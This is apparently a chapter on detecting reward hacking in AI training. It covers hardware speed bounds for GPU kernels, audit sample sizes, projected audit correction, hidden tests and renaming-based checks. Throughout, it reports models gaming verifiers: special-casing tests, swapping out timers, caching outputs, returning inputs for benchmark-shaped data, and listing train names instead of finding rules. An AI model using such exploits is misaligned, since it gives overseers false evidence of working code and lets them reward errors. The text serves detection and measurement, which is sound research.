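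An engineer who measures only reward can check whether a model has become willing to cheat by giving it impossible tasks. If honest passes never occur, one pass shows that the model is willing to cheat. A model that cheats on 38% of such tasks has a 95% chance of passing at least one of seven. At a cheating rate of 3%, the same chance requires 99 tasks.

The reward is informative here only because the engineer knows which tasks are impossible. The cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't give the rate on ordinary ones, where a model can succeed without cheating. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. When Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to the prompt, Sonnet 5.5 went from cheating on 22 of 60 tasks to cheating on 1. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt.

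### Programs that run faster than the hardware allows

GPU programs, known as kernels, usually earn a reward for speed, and hardware limits how fast an honest kernel can be. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculate this "speed of light" for each problem. A chip can do only so many arithmetic operations per second and move only so many bytes per second to and from memory. Even if it does both at once, the shortest possible runtime is

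$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

In one example, a kernel must move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's rated 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the bound.

The benchmark turns a kernel's runtime $T_k$ into a score by comparing it with the bound and with the runtime $T_b$ of a good existing solution:

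$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}.$$

If the bound is 50 microseconds and the existing solution takes 100, a kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5 and one that reaches the bound scores 1. A kernel that appeared to take 25 would score 2. Lin and colleagues define the score as lying between 0 and 1, and treat any runtime below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound. This is better than capping the score at 1, which would give a kernel with an impossible runtime the same reward as one that reaches the bound, making the two indistinguishable by score.

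In their tests, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 (14.5%) of the kernels that AI agents submitted because of reward hacking. They found these through checks on the running program and a language model that read the code, so the figure doesn't show how many hacks the score alone would have revealed. The most common hack (259 cases) was to calculate in a less precise number format than the task required. Such a kernel does less work and actually runs faster, so its runtime needn't be below the bound. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions with their own, which can report any runtime, including a believable one.

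#### When genuine work also beats the bound

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, applied a similar bound to 28 models, each of which wrote GPU versions of 30 standard scientific programs. In an early round, four models wrote solutions to one problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, that ran 24 to 78 times faster than the bound. The researchers had generated the link lengths at random, and so many were zero that the zero-length links connected the whole network. Every shortest route therefore had length zero, and the four models exploited this.

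In the same round, five models reached speeds of up to 54 times the bound on a problem that involved solving a system of equations. They replaced the intended method with a shortcut that works well only for certain kinds of system. All the test systems were of such a kind, as the task description had stated. Zhang and colleagues counted both cases as reward hacking and changed the inputs. When they reran all the models, only one solution to either problem exceeded the bound, and it did so by using reduced precision.

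Legitimate solutions can also beat the bound, which limits how well reward can detect hacks in these programs. Out of 840 attempts, the final results included 118 solutions that beat the bound and that the researchers accepted as legitimate. Of these, 66 used faster, less precise arithmetic while keeping the results as accurate as the task required. Another 37 kept data on the chip between steps, which avoided memory traffic that the bound had included. The other 15 used a different algorithm. One of these ran 201 times faster than the bound because Gemini 4 Neon replaced hundreds of repeated updates with a single calculation. Flagging everything above the bound would have raised 118 false alarms, and a higher threshold wouldn't have fixed this, since the fastest legitimate solution was further above the bound than any hack.

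The bound assumes a particular algorithm and number format, and a programmer can change both. Lin and colleagues describe a related weakness in their own bound, which depends on the size of the input data but not on its values, and so can't account for shortcuts that the values make possible. Such a shortcut is an optimisation if real data would have the same property and an exploit if it wouldn't, but the runtime doesn't show whether it would.

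#### Large speedups without a hardware bound

Many benchmarks compare a kernel only with a reference program, so the result depends as much on how slow the reference is as on how fast the kernel is. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over its reference and how far it is from the fastest speed the hardware allows. A kernel can be ten times faster than its reference and still be more than ten times slower than the hardware allows.

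Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had AI agents write three kernels. In early runs on one of them, the agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. The benchmark used the same input in every timed run, so the agents had stored the first output and returned it in later runs. After the researchers banned such storage, the accepted kernel for that problem was about 93 times faster than the reference. Yet the accepted kernel for another problem was 1,101 times faster. That problem was to select the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list, and many lists had fewer items than that. The kernel returned those lists whole, while the reference calculated every score. A speedup of 1,000 times was therefore suspicious for the first problem but reasonable for the second.

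Li and colleagues found a less conspicuous fake speedup. Their model started extra streams of work that the benchmark's timer didn't measure, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup with no real improvement. Across 250 problems, the speedups they accepted as genuine had a median of 1.42 times and a maximum of 120 times. An 18-fold speedup is unusual enough to justify a closer look, but well within the genuine range.

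#### Exploits with ordinary rewards

The cases so far attracted attention because their rewards were extreme, but an exploit can also produce an unremarkable reward. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a model that copies the reference program instead of writing a new kernel. The copy passes the correctness checks and runs about as fast as the original. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists similar tricks that don't require an implausible speed either, such as running a custom kernel and ignoring its output, or passing the result of a standard library routine through a kernel that only copies it.

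Suppose 30% of exploits run faster than any genuine kernel could, and the speeds of the other 70% have the same distribution as genuine ones. The total variation distance (TV) between exploited and genuine speeds is then 0.30. A detector can catch the extreme 30% without false alarms but can only guess about the rest, so its balanced accuracy is at most 0.65. If the engineer gives a reward of zero to every impossible speed, training stops reinforcing the extreme exploits but continues to reinforce the ordinary ones. The exploits that remain can't be distinguished from genuine successes by their rewards.

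### Estimating the distance from labelled cases

To measure how far apart the two distributions are, an engineer needs samples of exploited and genuine cases, labelled using something other than the reward. If the engineer labels every kernel above the hardware bound as exploited and all others as genuine, the reward will separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but only because the labels were based on it. Exploits that look ordinary will all be mislabelled as genuine.

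Impossible tasks provide some labels, because any success on them must be an exploit, and audits or hidden test suites can provide others. Collecting labels takes a lot of work when exploits are rare. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 kernels that had beaten a corrected reference and passed hidden tests. Two language-model judges both flagged six of them, and four of those were real hacks. At that rate, an engineer would have to examine more than 11,000 kernels to collect 100 exploited ones.

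Mistakes in the labels make the distance look smaller. If a share $a$ of the cases labelled genuine are really exploited, and these mislabelled cases are typical exploits, the two labelled groups' distributions differ by only $(1-a)\,\mathrm{TV}$. With 10% mislabelled, a true distance of 0.50 would appear as 0.45. Such mislabelling is a realistic problem. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating among successful attempts at the unaltered tasks, then checked some of the flagged attempts by hand and found that most were cheating.

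For a pass-or-fail reward, the estimated TV is the difference between the two groups' pass rates. For a reward with several possible values, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in each value's frequency, as in the formula for known distributions. For a continuous score, a common approach is to try every threshold and keep the one that best separates the groups.

#### A separation produced by luck

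All these estimates are biased upwards when the true distance is small. Suppose a tester has 100 genuine and 100 exploited cases whose scores come from the same continuous distribution. No detector can beat chance on new cases, but in this sample the shares of the two groups above any threshold will differ slightly by luck. At a threshold in the middle of the distribution, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The tester tries every threshold, flags either the scores above it or the scores below it, and keeps the best result.

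The largest difference found this way averages about 0.12. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half of that difference, so the tester will report an average balanced accuracy of about 0.56 for a worthless detector. In about one test in twenty, the figure will be 0.595 or higher.

The size of the bias depends on how much freedom the tester has. The table gives average results for 100 cases of each kind when the true distance is zero.

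| How the tester estimates the distance | Average estimated TV | Apparent balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in pass rates, both truly 80% | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Best threshold, flagging only higher scores | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Best threshold, flagging either side | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Frequencies in ten equally likely score ranges | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies of exact scores, with no two alike | 1 | 1 |

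In the last row, each score occurs only once, in one group or the other, so the formula gives a perfect separation. More data reduces the bias in the other rows. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the best threshold on either side gives an average balanced accuracy of about 0.52. Searching more widely increases the bias. If the tester tries twenty unrelated features of the reward record, such as its average, its variance and its longest run of passes, the best will typically have a balanced accuracy of about 0.60.

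#### Three ways to check the result

The simplest remedy is to hold out some of the cases. The tester chooses the threshold using 50 cases of each kind and measures the balanced accuracy on the other 50 of each. If the distributions are identical, the average result is exactly 0.50, because luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. But measuring on only half the cases is less precise, so a single result could easily be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. If the distributions differ, the held-out result tends to underestimate the best possible accuracy, because the chosen threshold is rarely ideal. A held-out balanced accuracy of $b$ is therefore evidence for a TV of at least $2b - 1$, apart from sampling error.

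A permutation test uses all the cases. The tester shuffles the labels "exploited" and "genuine" at random among the 200 scores, searches again for the best threshold, and records the balanced accuracy. Doing this 999 times shows what luck alone can produce. If $k$ of the shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is $(k+1)/1000$. Nearly half of the shuffles would reach 0.56, so a result of 0.56 is no evidence of a difference. The tester must repeat every choice for each shuffle, so if they picked the best of twenty features, they must search all twenty each time.

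If some tasks have both weaker tests and higher rewards, the groups can differ because of the tasks they came from. The tester can reduce this problem by shuffling labels only among attempts at the same task.

The third remedy is to report a confidence interval. Computing the AUROC of the raw reward doesn't require choosing a threshold, so this bias doesn't arise if the tester decides beforehand that higher rewards are more suspicious. With 100 cases of each kind and identical distributions, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the 95% interval extends roughly 0.08 on either side.

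Ghosh tested whether the number of consecutive failed test runs distinguished 55 attempts that cheated from 305 that did not. This is a real example that uses a sequence of results instead of a single reward. Zhong and colleagues found some support for a link between repeated failure and cheating, since allowing more than one submission raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. In Ghosh's data, however, the AUROC was 0.517, where 0.5 is chance, with a 95% interval from 0.407 to 0.621. Ghosh calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. On held-out attempts from a later experiment, the AUROC was 0.634, but the interval of 0.455 to 0.779 still included 0.5.

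The agents' behaviour explains why the failures were uninformative. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent read the tests, noticed the contradiction and wrote the special case before running anything. Ghosh found no reliable signal, but the held-out interval is wide enough to include a fairly useful detector, so the result does not show that no such signal exists.

Showing that the distributions nearly match takes more data. For a pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate near 80%, limiting the difference to five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 490 labelled cases of each kind, even if the two observed pass rates are equal. For a continuous score, no number of cases can rule out every difference without some assumption about the shape of the distributions. An exploit might leave a pattern in the sixth decimal place that no threshold would reveal. Without such an assumption, a tester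 can conclude only that particular detectors, such as all those that apply a single threshold, would gain little from the reward.

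## Checking rewarded answers by audit or by further tests

To find the accepted errors, an engineer has to observe something besides the reward. One option is an audit, in which someone determines whether an accepted answer meets the intended objective. Another is to run tests that did not contribute to the reward.

### What a second signal adds

The chain rule for mutual information gives the value of an additional signal. Let $Y$ be the label, exploited or genuine, $R$ the reward and $S$ the new signal. Then

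$$I(Y;R,S) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;S \mid R).$$

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the average number of bits that $S$ provides about $Y$ to someone who already knows $R$. The rule holds because learning $R$ and then $S$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ in two steps, and the two reductions add up to the total reduction.

If $S$ is a copy of the reward or is calculated from it, the last term is zero, so rerunning the same four leap-year tests adds no information. A new test can also add no information. Suppose half of the accepted leap-year programs implement the full calendar rule, 30% are lookup tables and 20% check only whether the year is divisible by 4. Before any further test, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an accepted program is correct.

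| Further test | Calendar rule | Lookup table | Divisible by 4 | Information about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | passes | passes | passes | 0 bits |
| 2024 | passes | fails | passes | 0.40 bits |
| 1900 | passes | passes | fails | 0.24 bits |
| 2024 and 1900 | passes both | fails 2024 | fails 1900 | 1 bit |

The lookup table passes the 1900 test because it answers "not a leap year" for any year outside its list. On its own, the 1900 test provides 0.24 bits of information. After the 2024 test, it provides 0.60 bits because it then settles every remaining case.

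A signal that identifies wrong answers well across all attempts may be useless among rewarded ones. Crashing is strong evidence that a program is wrong, but a program that crashes on the tests earns no reward, so a crash detector adds nothing once the reward is known. Similarly, a second language-model grader that gives high scores to the same vocabulary as the first will mostly repeat the first grader's mistakes.

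### How many answers to audit

A correct audit removes all uncertainty about one answer. If a share $a$ of accepted answers are wrong, $n$ random audits find no error with probability $(1-a)^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an engineer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)} \approx \frac{3}{a}.$$

That is 59 audits if 5% of accepted answers are wrong and 299 if 1% are.

If the engineer audits a sample of 59 accepted answers and finds none wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. But if 1% are wrong, an audit of that size finds no wrong answers 55% of the time. The result also applies only to the set of answers the engineer sampled from. A model can change during training, so a clean audit at step 100 is weak evidence about step 400.

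An audit has to sample accepted answers at random across tasks, since answers to the same task tend to share the same errors. It can estimate how many accepted answers are wrong, but it identifies only the wrong answers in the sample. For example, three errors in 59 audited answers would suggest that between about 1% and 14% of accepted answers are wrong.

#### When the auditor makes mistakes

If the auditor recognises only 80% of wrong answers and misses the rest at random, the detectable error share is a fifth smaller, so the required sample sizes rise from 59 to 74 and from 299 to 373. Auditing more answers will not reveal a kind of error that the auditor always misses.

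False accusations do more damage. If the auditor wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, 59 audits of entirely correct work will produce at least one accusation 70% of the time. With a catch rate of $s$ and a false-accusation rate of $f$, the auditor flags a share

$$m = sa + f(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

In principle an engineer can use this to recover the true error share from the flags, but the estimate is sensitive to $f$. If the auditor flags 5% of answers and catches 80% of errors, the estimated share is 3.8% when $f$ is 2% but only 1.3% when $f$ is 4%.

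With a 2% false-accusation rate, the auditor flags 2% of answers if none are wrong and about 2.8% if 1% are. Telling these rates apart with 5% error rates in both directions takes roughly 4,100 audits. Having someone re-examine every flagged answer takes much less work. An engineer who audits 373 answers will have about ten flags to check again, and if the second check removes all the false accusations, 373 audits are still enough.

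### Using audits to correct training

An engineer can also feed audit results back into training. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't guarantee a selective reduction in exploitation, and they propose a method called projected audit correction.

Let $p_H$ be the probability that the model produces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and $p_G$ the probability that it produces a correct answer. The verifier also accepts correct answers, so the acceptance probability is $p = p_G + p_H$. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises $p$ fastest, $g = \nabla p$.

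The correction first estimates $h = \nabla p_H$, the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. For each audited error, the algorithm calculates which parameter changes would make that answer more probable. It divides each result by the answer's chance of being audited, so if a quarter of accepted answers are audited, each error found counts four times. It then averages over all the model's answers, counting any that were correct, rejected or unaudited as zero.

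Moving against $h$ would reduce errors, but it could also reduce correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters. The algorithm therefore removes the part of $h$ that changes overall acceptance:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

It then changes the parameters in the direction $g - \lambda h_\perp$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$, the correction doesn't change how much acceptance grows for a small step, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct answers.

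For example, a model with two parameters might have $h = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla p_G = (2, -1)$, so that $g = (4, 0)$. Ordinary training then raises errors and correct answers at a rate of 8 each. Subtracting $3h$ without the projection makes errors fall at a rate of 7, but correct answers also fall, at a rate of 1. The projected direction is $h_\perp = (0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 3$, correct answers rise at a rate of 11, and errors still rise, at a rate of 5. With $\lambda = 10$, correct answers rise at a rate of 18 and errors fall at a rate of 2.

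#### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 5.1 of Moya and colleagues assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that $p_G$ and $p_H$ stay above zero. Its coverage assumption is that the audits include every accepted error the model has any chance of producing during the period. Under these conditions, errors fall and correct answers rise whenever

$$\lambda\,\|h_\perp\|^2 > h \cdot g,$$

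which in the example means $\lambda > 8$.

A further assumption about strength gives a guarantee for the whole period. Let $q = p_H/p$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The assumption is that $\|h_\perp\|^2/p \ge \kappa q$ throughout, for some constant $\kappa > 0$, so the correction always has enough to push against. Let $D$ be an upper limit on how fast ordinary training raises the logarithm of $p_H/p_G$. Then

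$$q(t) \le q^* + \big(q(0) - q^*\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad q^* = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}.$$

This upper limit starts at the initial share of errors and moves exponentially towards $q^*$. A stronger correction makes $q^*$ smaller.

Taken literally, the coverage assumption requires an engineer to have already found every error. Random auditing is more practical. The estimate of $h$ is right on average as long as every accepted answer has some chance of being audited, although the estimate from a single batch with few audits can point the wrong way. A fixed set of audits is riskier. When Moya and colleagues tried one that covered only a small share of the errors on their small neural network, the probability of errors stayed high.

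The theory also assumes that audit labels are exact, but the projection partly protects against random mistakes. If the auditor catches a share $s$ of errors and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct answers, the estimated direction is on average $sh + f(g-h)$. Removing the part along $g$ leaves $(s-f)h_\perp$, which is the right direction at reduced strength. An auditor that catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers would weaken the correction by 22%. Systematic mistakes are worse because they change the direction. If the auditor approves every lookup table, the correction treats lookup tables as correct answers.

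#### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, and the correct answer is the resulting twelve-digit string. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a twelve-digit hint in which only the last two digits are right, so a model that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

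The model first learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. The results below are averages over five runs, tested on combinations of rules and digits that the model had not seen in training.

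| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

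The final acceptance rates are nearly identical, at 99.4% for a model that is almost always wrong and 99.5% for one that is right 95% of the time. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

The projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. Without it, the correction amounts to penalising the errors that audits find, and this simpler method ended with slightly higher correctness. The projected version improved faster. After five rounds with full auditing, it reached 85% correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 66% without the projection. The two methods used different numbers of audits, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of auditing.

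Auditing was easy in this case because the researchers could calculate every correct answer, so the auditor made no mistakes, and because the hint encouraged one main kind of error. A few dozen audits may reveal much less about a coding model whose errors differ from task to task.

### Tests that the model was not rewarded on

Further tests can check rewarded answers in place of an auditor, automatically and at little expense. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) ran the same training with weak and with stronger tests to learn how weak tests affect a model. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

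Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, in five pairs of 400-step runs. The runs in each pair differed only in the tests that determined the reward, with one run using the original tests and the other using only the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the design and the main comparison before the training runs. The main comparison was of pass rates on 292 other tasks, always scored with the extra tests. Zhang set 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable loss.

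The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on new tasks than those trained on the weak tests, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. Training on the weak tests therefore did little harm to performance, but it inflated the reward, which was 8.37 points higher than in the runs with the extra tests. That higher reward did not reflect greater ability.

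Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones (14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last). Untrained models already produced many of the same wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not introduce new ones. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in this share either, although a modest rise in one of them could easily have gone undetected.

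In the digit experiment, by contrast, errors took over within 20 rounds. The starting share of errors may explain part of the difference, since more than half of the accepted answers there were wrong at the start. In Moya and colleagues' simple bandit problem, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong and fell throughout when 50% were. The copied hint was also a single shortcut that worked on every prompt, whereas in Zhang's largest group of confirmed errors on one task, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang's result covers small models and short tasks, and a larger model in a longer run might find a shortcut it can reuse.

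#### How many of the failures were real errors

A program that fails an extra test may still be correct. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed 1,342 of them, or 47.6%, as wrong. The 95% interval is 36% to 61%. Treating the programs as independent would give an interval of about 46% to 49%, which is too narrow because programs for the same task tend to fail for the same reason. For the two other models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

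Many of the remaining failures came from defects in the extra tests. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution that generated the expected answers has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests require a wrong answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the correct answer is 1. Another task specifies whole-number inputs, but three of its extra tests use decimals, which make valid programs crash. Some correct programs failed only because they were too slow for the larger inputs.

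The audit went through several corrections. In an early check of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In a later check of 20 programs labelled wrong, closer review overturned six labels. As Zhang revised the rules, the share of confirmed errors fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Counting every failed extra test as exploitation would have given about twice the true amount.

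The extra tests were still useful for deciding which tasks to check. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This score predicted where false passes would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training tasks that it marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

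Extra tests can save many audits. If 15% of rewarded programs fail the extra tests and about half of those are wrong, roughly 7% of all rewarded programs are errors, and it takes about 41 random audits to have a 95% chance of finding one. On the leaky tasks, the error rate would be about 22%, and 13 audits would be enough.

#### Language models as auditors

Language models can do some of this auditing, but how well they do depends on which model wrote the program. Reading the code without running it, GPT-5.6 separated small models' confirmed errors from their correct programs with an AUROC of about 0.96, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so with an AUROC of about 0.89. Zhang then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judge their own programs, and their AUROCs were only 0.62 and 0.64. They did no better on each other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the stronger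 models' errors rather than leniency towards their own work, although two models on one benchmark are weak evidence.

### Hidden inputs for GPU programs

*KernelBench-Verified* adds hidden tests to KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a language model writes a GPU kernel to replace code from the PyTorch library. The original benchmark checks each kernel on random inputs between 0 and 1. The hidden tests also multiply these inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and a kernel must be correct on all four versions.

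One problem requires a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the benchmark, and otherwise computed the function correctly. Since all the original inputs were positive, the kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. It failed on negative inputs of the same dimensions. A test that changed only the size of the input would have missed the shortcut.

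On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models tested wrote a kernel that passed the original check but failed a hidden one. Of these problems, 26 involved a single operation, where a shortcut is easiest to find. Some failures were unintentional mistakes. One kernel, for instance, used a variance formula that is accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1 but loses precision on larger ones. The original check still accepted this kernel, so training with that check would reinforce the mistake.

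The main result of *KernelBench-Verified* is that the average speed of GPT-5.5's code relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of that drop is unrelated to exploitation. Besides adding hidden tests, the researchers switched on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which made the comparison harder. On problems that combine several operations, the change of mode lowered the ratio from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the ratio from 1.37 to 1.17 before the change of mode.

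### Errors that both sets of tests miss

A wrong answer can also pass the hidden tests, particularly when they resemble the original ones. One KernelBench problem multiplies each column of a large table of predictions by that column's target, which is 1 or −1, and then averages a penalty over the whole table. A kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 applied the targets to the rows instead. With random inputs, the average over a billion entries is almost the same either way. Rescaling the inputs or changing their sign doesn't alter this, so the kernel, which ran 8.3 times faster than PyTorch, passed every test.

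*KernelBench-Verified* confirmed four hacks among its 453 fast kernels, including that one. The true number of errors is uncertain because the paper counted only kernels that both language-model judges had flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the judges, alone flagged eight others, which the paper describes as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose outputs stayed within the permitted tolerance. If that description is right, these eight are also incorrect kernels that passed the tests, and there are twice as many of them as confirmed hacks.

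At least one of the four confirmed hacks is doubtful. It is a kernel that computes a running product along each row, and once the product reaches exactly zero, it stops and leaves the rest of the row at zero. This is wrong only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row, since zero times any finite number is zero. One judge mistakenly objected that it would give wrong results for inputs of 1 or more. The kernel's speed does depend on the benchmark's inputs, which drive the product to zero quickly, so it exploits the timing more than the correctness check.

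For three problems, the specified operations always produce zero, so no choice of test inputs would have helped. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for apparent speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. The outputs are correct, so the flaw is in the tasks, and the researchers removed those tasks.

A larger test suite doesn't necessarily include everything the smaller one checked. For 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks, the original and extra tests have no inputs in common. In the runs that Zhang rewarded with the extra tests alone, 1.4% of rewarded programs failed the original tests. Running both suites is therefore better than replacing one with the other. But once the extra tests become part of the reward, every accepted answer passes them, so they can't help identify which accepted answers are wrong.

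An engineer can estimate what both suites miss by auditing answers that pass both. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong and further tests catch 70% of these without rejecting any correct ones, about 3.2% of the remaining answers are still wrong. The engineer would then need to audit 92 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one, compared with 29 before the further tests. The more errors the further tests catch, the more audits it takes to confirm that any remain.

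## Scoring again under changed conditions

An audit requires a judge who can recognise a correct answer, and further tests require new expected results. A third option is to score the same answer again after a change that shouldn't affect a correct answer's score. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so a correct leap-year program gives the same results for 2396, 2400, 2399 and 2423 as for 1996, 2000, 1999 and 2023. The lookup table returns "not a leap year" for 2396 and fails. To run this check, the engineer only has to know that the pattern repeats.

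A detector that can't see the program can still use two rewards, one from the original run and one from a second run under changed conditions. The limit for a single reward doesn't apply because the first reward doesn't determine the second. Programs that produce the same outputs on the original inputs may produce different outputs on the altered ones.

### How much a second score can add

Suppose an engineer has a set of genuine and exploited answers that all earned a reward of 1. The engineer renames the inputs of each task and scores the same answers again. This time, 95% of the genuine answers and 20% of the exploited ones pass.

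| Result | Genuine | Exploited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the original check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Passes after renaming | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Fails after renaming | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The TV distance between the original rewards of exploited and genuine answers is 0. After renaming, it is half of 0.75 + 0.75, or 0.75. The best detector flags every answer that fails after renaming. It detects 80% of exploited answers and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.875. An exploited answer is 16 times as likely to fail as a genuine one. If 10% of the answers are exploited, a failure raises the probability of exploitation to 64%, and a pass lowers it to about 2%.

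Renaming the inputs a second time may not catch any more exploits. If the remaining 20% of exploits don't depend on names, they will still pass after every renaming, and the TV distance will stay at 0.75. Similarly, the divide-by-four program passes the leap-year tests after a shift of 400 years and would also pass after a shift of 800, so catching it requires a different kind of check.

The result of Moya and colleagues about correctness rules still applies when answers are scored again. If two explanations involve the same answers and differ only in which ones count as correct, the second score is the same under both. Someone still has to decide that a correct answer should keep its score after the change. That takes some knowledge of the task, but less than solving it does.

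### Renaming the objects in a logic task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use this idea to test whether language models find general rules. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

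The original verifier checks only whether the rule gives every train the right label. A model can therefore pass without finding a pattern by listing the eastbound trains by name, as in "train0 is eastbound". Isomorphic perturbation testing checks the same answer again after renaming the trains and cars, so that train0 might become t1, while keeping their colours and other attributes the same. A rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

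The method assumes that names carry no meaning, which is true by design in these tasks. A rule that never mentions a name gives the same labels after renaming, so it can't cause a false alarm unless the verifier malfunctions. The method can miss other shortcuts, such as a rule that identifies each eastbound train by its combination of colours and shapes. Such a rule would amount to a list of the eastbound trains, but renaming wouldn't change its labels.

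#### Which models took shortcuts

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty and counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed the original check but failed after renaming. An online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives results for many more models on the same tasks. The table shows a selection.

| Model and reasoning effort | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Tasks solved with a rule that survived renaming |
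|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, medium | 368 | 47% |
| o3 Mini | 140 | 62% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high | 83 | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medium | 57 | 55% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium | 32 | 68% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low | 0 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 81% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 32% |

The original reward would have ranked some of these models wrongly. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 Nano found a real rule for about 3% and took a shortcut on 184 (74%), so the original verifier would have accepted about 77% of its answers. GPT-5 found a real rule for 50% and took one shortcut, so the verifier would have accepted only about 50% of its answers.

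Some of the shortcuts looked like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 defined an eastbound train as one that contains car0_1 or another car from a long list of names. Renaming exposes this answer as easily as it exposes a plain list.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The models in their study trained without it took no shortcuts, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it. The researchers also had to assume how the closed models were trained. Many other reasoning models on the leaderboard took no shortcuts. The evidence therefore suggests that this kind of training can produce shortcuts but often doesn't.

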